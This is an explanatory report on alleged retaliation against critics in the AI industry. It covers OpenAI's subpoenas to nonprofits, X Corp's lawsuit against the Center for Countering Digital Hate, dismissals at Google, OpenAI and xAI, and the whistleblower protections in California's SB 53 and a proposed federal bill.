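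Encode refused to produce documents and, according to Calvin, heard nothing more. Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some materials and refused other requests. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted, at least at first. On 10 October, Kwon posted that OpenAI was "still" curious whether Encode was working with a competitor, which suggests that it had not found a link between Encode and Musk by then.

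OpenAI asked a judge to compel Meta to answer, but it did not do the same with Encode. An honest litigant could also have dropped the matter, since after the August ruling OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to expect a judge to refuse. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI never wanted the documents.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, and they probably did little to help the restructuring. Musk's case continued, and in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent it to a jury trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

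In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether he had sued in time, and the court found that he had not. His defeat is therefore not evidence for or against OpenAI's suspicion that he was behind its critics.

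That month another judge allowed the plaintiffs in a copyright case against OpenAI to obtain deposition transcripts from Musk's suit, including Sam Altman's (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026)). Evidence from one lawsuit can end up in another, so a group with confidential sources has one more reason to resist a broad subpoena.

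### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston told Field that the episode "kind of made us uninsurable." When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

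These harms could have occurred whatever OpenAI intended. An insurer worried about the dispute might have refused The Midas Project even if OpenAI had asked only one question about Musk. The breadth of the demands did create other costs. Grimmelmann expected the searches to be expensive and thought that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost as much. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. He also compared OpenAI's conduct to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits critical of X, the best known of which is the suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

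The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before speaking, but he said this was to keep attention on the bill. Johnston wrote that the tactic might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green". People who had spoken to the groups in confidence had more to fear. The Midas Project had relied on private conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, its report on the company, and the subpoena covered its records of those conversations. A former employee who read about this and decided not to talk to the next researcher would probably never tell anyone.

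## X Corp.'s lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A nonprofit can sometimes fend off a subpoena with a written objection, as Encode did with OpenAI's, but it will usually lose a lawsuit if it ignores it. On 31 July 2023 X Corp., the social media company formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. X was not an AI company when it sued, but its owner, Elon Musk, merged it with xAI in March 2025, and X has continued the case since.

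The case is unusual because the federal judge who dismissed it, Charles Breyer, also wrote that X had sued to punish criticism. He gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024).

### The reports and X's claims

CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019 and so accepted terms of service that prohibited scraping without the company's consent. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon announced an amnesty for banned users. In February 2023 CCDH published *Toxic Twitter*, a report estimating that ten reinstated accounts would generate up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. Its researchers disclosed that they had collected 9,615 of those accounts' posts with SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's search function.

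X also objected to how CCDH had obtained data from Brandwatch, which sells software for analysing social media and had licensed X's data. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X said that the European Climate Foundation was, and that it had shared its login with CCDH from early 2021. CCDH used Brandwatch data in a March 2021 report on opponents of COVID vaccines and in a November 2022 article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen.

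X made four claims. It alleged that CCDH broke the terms of service by scraping and violated a federal anti-hacking law by using the borrowed login. The other two claims, which overlapped, accused CCDH of interfering with Brandwatch's contract. X also sued the foundation and unnamed people it described as CCDH's supporters and funders, whom it hoped to identify later.

X had a clear commercial interest in suing. It said that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five had shelved planned campaigns. It estimated its loss at "at least tens of millions of dollars".

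### Early dismissal under California law

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is meant to wear down someone who has spoken on a public issue. Legal bills may ruin the defendant even if they win. California's anti-SLAPP statute therefore lets a defendant ask the judge to strike a weak claim early in the case.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from something she did to further her right to speak freely or petition the government, in connection with a public issue. She need not show at this point that she acted lawfully. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning. If the defendant argues only that the claim is legally inadequate, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. A plaintiff whose claims fail must pay the other side's legal fees, according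 to MediaPost's *Musk Seeks To Revive Battle With Hate Speech Researchers*. The statute covers only state-law claims, so Breyer had to consider the federal hacking claim separately.

In *Equilon Enterprises v. Consumer Cause* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who files an anti-SLAPP motion need not prove that the plaintiff intended to chill speech. A successful motion therefore shows that a claim over protected activity was weak, but not that it was retaliatory.

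The protection has since become less reliable in federal court. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) report in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* that in October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a defendant can no longer appeal immediately when a judge denies such a motion. A critic who loses at this stage may now have to pay for discovery and even a trial before a higher court reviews the denial. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether federal courts should apply the state's statute at all.

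### How the judge inferred the motive

Breyer dismissed the whole case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied mainly on X's complaint and what its lawyers told him at a hearing. No witness had testified, and nobody had seen X's internal messages.

X argued that its claims arose from the taking of data and had nothing to do with speech. Breyer answered that gathering information for publication is itself protected. Each state claim also required X to have suffered damage, and the only damage X had linked to those claims was from advertisers' reaction to what CCDH published. X's lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had alleged no loss that X would have suffered if CCDH "had scraped and discarded the information".

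X also had not sued for defamation. To win such a claim, a company as prominent as X would have to prove that CCDH published something false and either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. X called the reports distorted and incorrect in its complaint, but when Breyer asked why it had not sued for defamation, its lawyer said "we simply did not bring it". Breyer concluded that X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to prove the reports false. The First Amendment does not allow this, because plaintiffs could otherwise avoid the strict rules on defamation by renaming their claims.

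The missing defamation claim is telling about X Corp.'s motive only in combination with the company's demand for tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A company that cared only about scraping would also have left out a defamation claim, but it would not have demanded that money.

The contract claim was also defective because, under California law, a party that breaks a contract owes only for losses it could have foreseen when it agreed to the contract. CCDH could hardly have known in 2019 that Musk would buy Twitter and bring back the banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading about it.

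At the hearing, X proposed to add other losses. It said its staff had spent "dozens, if not over a hundred" hours investigating, and that new measures against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps more than a hundred thousand. These costs would have followed from the scraping itself, but X was asking for roughly a hundred times even the highest of those figures for the effects of the reports.

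Breyer refused to let X amend the claim. CCDH had stated in its report which tool it used and what it collected, so he saw little for X to investigate. He thought that if X had spent money in response, it did so to protect its image, a wish he called "entirely reasonable from a business point of view". He also thought X had sued to punish CCDH and perhaps to deter other critics. The motive was legally relevant because a judge may refuse an amendment that a party seeks in order to cause delay.

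As further evidence, he cited X's lawsuit against Media Matters, another nonprofit, which had reported that major brands' advertisements were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. Musk had promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" beforehand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025), X pursued defamation claims against Media Matters in several courts for 15 months. X was evidently willing to accuse a critic of defamation when it thought it could, so the lack of such a claim against CCDH is more conspicuous.

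The argument from damages shows that CCDH's speech caused the loss X complained of, but not that the speech caused X to sue. Breyer accepted that X might conceivably have sued over scraping that led to no published reports, but X's own figures make this hard to believe. X said the reports cost it tens of millions of dollars and the scraping a tiny fraction of that, which indicates that it minded the reports more.

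X's commercial motive doesn't rule out retaliation, though such a motive might when a company cuts off a competitor. X wanted its advertisers back, a normal business aim, but CCDH had driven them away only by criticising X. A lawsuit meant to recover the lost money was therefore brought because of the criticism.

Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms or used the Brandwatch login without authorisation. The hacking claim failed because X had to show technological harm, such as corrupted files, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch. The claims about Brandwatch's contract failed partly because CCDH had not persuaded Brandwatch to do anything. CCDH may therefore have both broken rules and been sued in retaliation.

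### X's defence of its motive

X maintains that a company may enforce its terms and protect its users' data against anyone, including a critic. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X, in its appeal, accused Breyer of turning a "garden-variety" contract and tort case into one about free speech. X also argued that CCDH was an activist group trying to damage X's business and was not gathering news. MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* quotes X's later argument that it sought only economic damages under laws "that require promises to be kept".

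This is mostly right in principle. Criticising a company doesn't exempt a nonprofit from its contracts with that company, and Breyer himself said that big companies may sue small nonprofits if the suit is otherwise sound. But the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free expression, joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in supporting CCDH. They argued that courts should not enforce a ban on scraping when a company uses it to get around the standard for defamation.

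The claim about user data is weaker. X's lawyers argued that people expect to be able to edit or delete their posts, and that scraping prevents this. That concern matters for a private person whose deleted post survives in somebody's database, but it hardly applies to ten accounts whose posts, by CCDH's count, had been displayed 2.5 billion times. Facebook's privacy argument against the NYU researchers was stronger, because their tool ran in volunteers' browsers.

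The borrowed login is the stronger part of X's case. Most companies would object to an outsider using a customer's password, whatever the outsider wrote afterwards. X did not sue Brandwatch, which had promised to keep the data secure. But X said Brandwatch had known nothing about the arrangement, and companies seldom sue a partner that someone else has deceived.

X could also point out that it sued other scrapers that summer. On 6 July it sued unidentified defendants in Texas, and it had a case pending in California against Bright Data, which it accused of scraping and selling millions of records. Breyer cited both suits to illustrate harmful scraping, since X alleged in each that the traffic had strained its servers. The suits also count somewhat in X's favour, because they show that it was already pursuing scrapers for reasons unrelated to criticism.

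But they are a poor comparison for a nonprofit that collected fewer than ten thousand public posts. Breyer's order mentions no lawsuit against anyone who scraped a similarly small amount and published something favorable about X.

### Two tests for a retaliatory lawsuit

Antitrust law has a demanding test for abusive litigation. A company is normally immune from antitrust liability for going to court, even when its lawsuit hurts a competitor, unless the suit is a sham. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a sham suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. The court considers motive only if the suit is baseless, and then asks whether the plaintiff was using the burden of the legal process, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor.

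Columbia and other film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The studios lost, but the Supreme Court held that their suit was not a sham, because they had reasonable grounds for bringing it. Their motive therefore did not matter.

The antitrust test would not apply directly to CCDH, which doesn't compete with X. If it were applied anyway, X would probably pass, because the terms forbade scraping and CCDH had admitted to it in print. On damages, X could cite *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised him confidentiality and then named him, after which he lost his job. Breyer distinguished that case because the newspapers broke their promise by publishing, whereas CCDH had never promised not to criticise Twitter. He was probably right, but a reasonable lawyer could have argued otherwise.

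A less demanding test is whether the plaintiff seeks roughly the damages that the alleged breach would have caused if the defendant had never published anything. Breyer used a similar comparison to decide which damages the First Amendment allows. He took it from a case in which anti-abortion activists had entered Planned Parenthood's conferences under false pretences and secretly filmed its staff. Planned Parenthood could recover what it spent on dealing with the infiltration and preventing another, because it would probably have spent that money even if the videos had never come out. It could not recover losses caused by the public's reaction to them. In its contract claim, X sought only the second kind of loss until the hearing. Its hacking claim did include the cost of investigating the borrowed login, but X put that at just over $5,000, compared with tens of millions for lost advertising.

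Comparing the alleged wrong with the source of the claimed loss gives useful evidence of motive, but it can make an ordinary lawsuit look retaliatory or a retaliatory one look ordinary. If a burglar steals a company's unreleased product design and posts it online, nearly all of the loss comes from publication, yet a company that sues for that loss is not punishing criticism. A mismatch between the wrong and the loss is suspicious mainly when the defendant's opinions or true statements caused the loss, as CCDH's apparently did.

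A careful company can also retaliate without any mismatch. Suppose twelve researchers copy a confidential test set from an AI company's server. The company sends polite letters to eleven of them and sues the twelfth, Priya, who had published an article calling its safety claims false. It asks for $30,000, the true cost of replacing the test set, and wins. Priya has spent $200,000 on lawyers. The suit passes both tests, since she did copy the files and the company asked for no more than it had lost. The only sign that it sued her because of the article is that the other eleven copied the same files and got letters instead.

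Even a libel suit brought in good faith is retaliation in the broad sense, because it responds to something the defendant said, but it may still be lawful and deserved. Breyer allowed for this when he wrote that if CCDH's publications were defamatory, "that would be one thing".

Losing a lawsuit proves very little about motive. Companies misread contracts and overestimate their damages, and sometimes the law is unsettled until a court decides their case. If X had sued a large commercial scraper over server costs and lost because it kept poor records, nobody would have inferred a grudge. The evidence against X comes from what it asked for, and would be just as strong if X had won.

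### The appeal

X appealed. Its reply brief, quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), complained that Breyer had converted its "vanilla" claims into a defamation claim it never made. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* records that the Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on 30 September 2026 and had not yet ruled. The judges seemed unconvinced by X, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned its theory of contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

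The appeals court could uphold the dismissal on damages alone, without addressing why X sued. If it revives the case, the case will go back for discovery, which would be expensive for CCDH. But CCDH could then ask for X's internal messages about the decision to sue, which X has so far not had to disclose because the case was dismissed early.

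## Dismissals at Google, OpenAI and xAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studied X from outside, using public posts and a borrowed login. An employee who criticises her own company usually knows far more about it than an outside researcher does, and has more chances to break its rules. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, her messages are on the company's servers, and anything she shows an outsider may count as a leak, so an AI company that wants a reason to dismiss her can often find a real one.

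It therefore helps to ask the same questions about every dismissal: whether the misconduct was real, whether others lost their jobs for similar conduct, who decided to fire the person, and when the company first raised the problem.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including bias and the energy used to train them. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would work out a date to leave if it refused. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising how Google treated women and minority staff and advising colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing.

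On 2 December 2020 Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective that day. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. If she resigned, there was no dismissal to explain. But she had proposed agreeing on a later departure date, and Google set the date itself. According to the text she posted, Google made her departure immediate because her message to the list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

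Google had therefore cited a critical message as a reason for ending her job immediately. It could answer that it objected to a manager telling staff to stop work, whatever her opinions, and the email is also consistent with that explanation. Still, it is hard to believe that the criticism didn't affect at least the timing.

The dispute over the paper was separate. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that Gebru had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Her colleagues replied that, according to Google's own data, nearly half of all papers reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. If so, Gebru broke a rule that many of her colleagues were also breaking, and lateness is a poor explanation for Google's treatment of the paper. However, Google did not give lateness as the reason for ending her employment.

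### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and the alleged leak

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, and OpenAI rejects an important part of his account.

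Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he also gave it to a couple of board members. By his account, this angered the company's leaders, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

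Later, Aschenbrenner said, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and government, his loyalty, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI then went through his messages and documents and found that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures. He said that people at OpenAI often asked outsiders for comments this way, and that he had first removed a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

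His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him it was firing him, not just warning him, because of the security memo. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. In his account, the incident came after his memo, so he and Bourgeois may have meant different incidents.

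Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document but disputes that it was a breach. Izmailov's dismissal suggests that OpenAI also punished suspected leaks by people who had not sent memos to the board, but the comparison is weak because OpenAI has not said publicly what either man allegedly leaked. Researchers who sent similar drafts to outsiders would be a much better comparison, and there should be plenty of them if the practice was as common as Aschenbrenner said.

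He says OpenAI found the leak only after deciding to search his files. If the company was looking for the source of a press story, it may have come across the document by chance. If it searched because he had gone to the board, his criticism contributed to the dismissal even if the document was confidential.

The remark about why he was fired rather than warned would be strong evidence if OpenAI really made it. It would mean that OpenAI disciplined him for the leak but chose dismissal over a warning because of the memo, which makes the memo a but-for cause of the dismissal. The remark could also be innocent, since employers punish second offences more harshly and someone may have meant only that he already had a warning on file.

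That defence depends on what the earlier warning was for. OpenAI could reasonably have warned him for spreading details of its security weaknesses too widely. If it warned him for telling the board about them, the warning was retaliation, and any dismissal that relied on it was partly retaliation too. The text of the warning might show which reason OpenAI had.

### Three more OpenAI researchers

OpenAI gave a similar reason for three dismissals it announced on 1 October 2026. The company accused Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of breaking its policies, particularly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026). All three belonged to the safety team, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential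 company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after an internal investigation.

The three researchers fired by OpenAI say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR). All three had posted about safety regularly in the weeks before they were fired. Their posts make the claim somewhat plausible, but the timing is weak evidence because a dismissal on almost any date would have followed a post.

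A list of everyone at OpenAI who dealt with the same outside organisation would help test the company's explanation. The explanation would be harder to believe if others had shared similar material, never posted about safety and kept their jobs. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had shared such material, posts about safety were probably not the reason.

Safety researchers are also at greater risk of breaking confidentiality rules than most of their colleagues, because their work often involves showing things to outsiders. Companies could therefore fire them for leaks unusually often even if nobody objected to their opinions.

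### Ryan Beiermeister and the discrimination complaint

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy and oversaw the rules on how people may use its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. She had earlier told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. She reportedly feared that it would harm users, that OpenAI could not keep it away from teenagers, and that the company's protections against child exploitation material were too weak.

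OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" at the company.

An outsider can't tell from this whether the discrimination happened. OpenAI has published no findings, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a careful employer keeps such complaints private to protect the people involved. An employer also has to take them seriously. Title VII protects men as well as women from sex discrimination, and it protects anyone who complains from retaliation. OpenAI could not have dropped a colleague's complaint just because the person he accused was an internal critic.

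Her objections to adult mode are also weaker evidence of retaliation than they may seem. Raising objections to products is part of a head of product policy's job, so almost any dismissal from that job will follow some objection. The case for retaliation would be stronger if the complaint surfaced only after a quarrel over adult mode, or if a manager had looked for someone to make it. It would be weaker if other opponents of the feature kept their jobs, or if OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings.

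On the public evidence, hers is the weakest case for retaliation among the OpenAI dismissals, because only the order of events connects her objections to her dismissal. Aschenbrenner can point to a formal warning about his memo and a remark that, if OpenAI made it, comes close to an admission.

### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

Devin Kim sued his former employer, xAI, and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. He accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, about five months after Kim lost his job.

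Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training. Within months xAI promoted him to a leadership position. He later led work on research tooling, the software other researchers used to develop the company's chatbot, Grok.

Kim says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says he warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal quotes his allegation that this neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

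Kim blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, more than Elon Musk. He says that Musk expected the company to test its models properly and that Ba disregarded this. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports further allegations that Ba tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for a model called Grok Code 1, and that he would rather release a riskier model than one that performed worse.

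Kim was due to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met him shortly beforehand and dismissed him without a clear explanation. He lost equity in the company as a result. He is seeking compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's labour laws, according to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026).

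xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment when he sued, and no court had tested his claims. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation and about a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that he would be its president. A plaintiff who wants a settlement may well choose such a moment, but that has no bearing on whether he is telling the truth about September 2025.

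### The New York hearing

Kim repeated his allegations before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. He said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that he also testified that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

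If the boss was Ba and he said this, he thought little of Kim's work. But a manager can think for a year that a subordinate's cause is hopeless without dismissing him for it. The staffing figure makes it more believable that Kim had something to complain about, but it is also weak evidence of why he lost his job.

The company attended only after the council subpoenaed it. Its witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying.

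Menin gave no proof of this in Kang's account. Ba dismissed Kim before SpaceX owned xAI, and lobbyists do not normally follow personnel matters. It is more surprising that the lobbyist had not heard of the allegations, since Reuters and Bloomberg had reported them in June and Kim was testifying at the same hearing. The company may have briefed her badly or told her to say little. Either way, it gave the council no reason for the dismissal.

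### Why Ba might have dismissed Kim

xAI had offered no public account of any misconduct by Kim when he sued or at the hearing. Its silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise them to say as little as possible. But if xAI eventually tells the court that Kim performed badly, the judge and jury will want to see records of it from before September 2025. The promotion suggests that the company thought well of him in 2024, though a good engineer can turn out to be a poor manager.

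Business Insider reported that xAI laid off about 500 data annotators, the workers who label and check examples for training Grok, in mid-September 2025. An employer already cutting staff needs less special reason to dismiss one more person. But the annotators did a very different job from Kim's, so they are a poor comparison. Other leaders of technical teams who left that autumn would be a better one.

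It is clearer who made the decision, at least on Kim's account. Ba made it, and he knew about the complaints because he had been rejecting them. The claim about Musk also suggests a motive. If Musk had ordered safety testing and Ba had ignored him, a presentation to the company's leaders could have exposed Ba. Kim would then have been reporting a breach of the owner's instructions, which threatens a supervisor more than disagreement does.

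The claim about Musk does not excuse the company. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the whistleblower law under which Wallen Lawson sued PPG, also applies to anyone acting on an employer's behalf. Ba's seniority also matters for punitive damages, because California generally allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in or approved the wrong. A co-founder who ran technical teams probably counts as one of these.

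Kim had complained so often that a dismissal at any time would have come soon after a complaint. The timing of his presentation is more informative because it was a single event on a known date. If such presentations were held once a year, about one in 52 unrelated dismissals would fall in the week before one. But a manager who has already decided to dismiss someone for ordinary reasons is unlikely to let him address the leadership first. Suppose that 80 per cent of retaliatory dismissals of people in Kim's position happen in that week, and 20 per cent of dismissals for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which is useful but far below 52.

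Ba may also have wanted to stop the presentation more than to punish Kim for earlier complaints. The two motives are hard to separate, as they were when Facebook suspended the NYU researchers. The difference matters less under California law, because section 1102.5 also forbids employers to retaliate against someone they believe "may disclose" a violation.

Kim still has to show that his warnings were the kind the section protects. The section's text covers only violations of American law, so the European testing requirement does not count, although Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, which represents employees, describes the section as also covering threats to public health or safety. xAI could also argue that predicting that a company will eventually break the law does not count as disclosing a violation. Kim's complaints about discrimination may therefore help him more in court than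 his warnings about weapons, since American law forbids many kinds of discrimination but in September 2025 had few rules on how carefully a company had to test a chatbot.

If Kim's account is accurate, his complaints very probably contributed to his dismissal. Checking his account would mostly require evidence that xAI holds, such as Ba's messages from that month. Ba has since left the company, so he may have less reason to defend its version of events, or he may be more concerned with defending his own.

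### Selective discipline

An employer practises *selective discipline* when it enforces a rule against its critics but lets other people break it. For example, a company might discover that 40 employees had sent internal documents to outsiders and dismiss only the one who had written to the board. He did break the rule, but he would still have his job if he had not written to the board, so proving the breach does not settle whether the dismissal was retaliation.

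Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, shows how a dispute about retaliation can lead to a breach of company rules. In February 2021 Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been using software to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Companies have good reasons to forbid copying private data, but an employee who suspects retaliation may fairly want to copy her evidence before the company closes her account.

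Employees can't expect a complaint to protect them from discipline for something else. Suppose Owen reports on Monday that his company has skipped a required test, and on Tuesday sends a customer's medical records to a friend. Even if his report is true and important, the company should be able to dismiss him if it would dismiss anyone else who shared those records. Otherwise customers would have less protection from employees who had filed complaints.

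The practical difficulty is that dismissals are rare, so comparisons rest on very few people. Suppose that the company with 40 leakers has four known critics among them. It dismisses four people in all, and two of them are critics. That is half of the critics and about 6 per cent of the other 36. If it had picked the four at random, the chance of getting at least two critics would have been

(3,780 + 144 + 1) / 91,390 ≈ 4.3 per cent.

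The denominator is the number of ways to choose four people from 40, and the three numbers in the numerator count the choices that include exactly two, three or four critics. A result this lopsided would be unusual if criticism and dismissal were unconnected.

If one of the dismissed critics had sent out the design of an unreleased model, and nobody else had, he would belong in a different comparison. That would leave 39 leakers, three of them critics, and three dismissals, including one critic. The chance of at least one critic among three random dismissals is about 22 per cent, so this result would not be surprising. One decision about whose offence was worse would have removed most of the statistical evidence. In a real dispute the company and the critic would disagree about that decision, so it helps if someone grades the offences without knowing who committed them.

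### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It prohibits them from retaliating against certain employees for certain reports, and from using contracts or policies to prevent those reports. It also requires the larger developers to publish safety frameworks.

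The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of *critical safety incidents*, such as a death caused by a developer losing control of a model. It excludes most other employees and all independent contractors.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

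A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations. If she sues, the burdens of proof are the same as in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, California's contributing-factor rule. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

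| Departure | After SB 53 took effect? | Concern covered? | Recipient covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | No | No | Managers, yes; a staff mailing list, mostly no |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No | Doubtful, as he warned mainly of theft | Board members, probably; outside researchers, no |
| Kim, 2025 | No | Weapons, possibly; discrimination, no | Supervisors, yes |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Depends which colleagues she told |
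| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Yes | Depends on what they reported | An outside evaluator, no |

Kim lost his job less than a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Even if the law had been in force, xAI could have argued that the head of research tooling was not responsible for the risk of safety incidents. If the law covered only people who worked on safety training, it would protect few employees at companies with few safety staff. At xAI, by Kim's figures, it would have protected three of 200 technical employees.

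Section 1102.5 partly fills that gap, because it protects employees whatever their job. SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee can now report a violation of it under the older law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A tooling engineer who reports that her employer skipped tests it had promised may therefore be disclosing a violation of state law, whereas before 2026 she might have disclosed only a broken promise.

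The three OpenAI researchers are the most likely of these people to have held covered jobs. SB 53 would not protect them for sending confidential material to an outside evaluator. But if they had also raised a catastrophic risk with their managers, the law would protect that report, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the outside disclosure alone.

Beiermeister's reported concerns about teenagers and erotica fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. She would have a stronger claim under section 1102.5 if she had told OpenAI that adult mode would break a particular child protection law, but objecting only that the feature was unwise would not be enough.

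### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate referred its version to its labour committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

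The bill is broader than SB 53. It covers employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. It protects reports about violations of federal law involving AI, a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days, and win reinstatement and double back pay.

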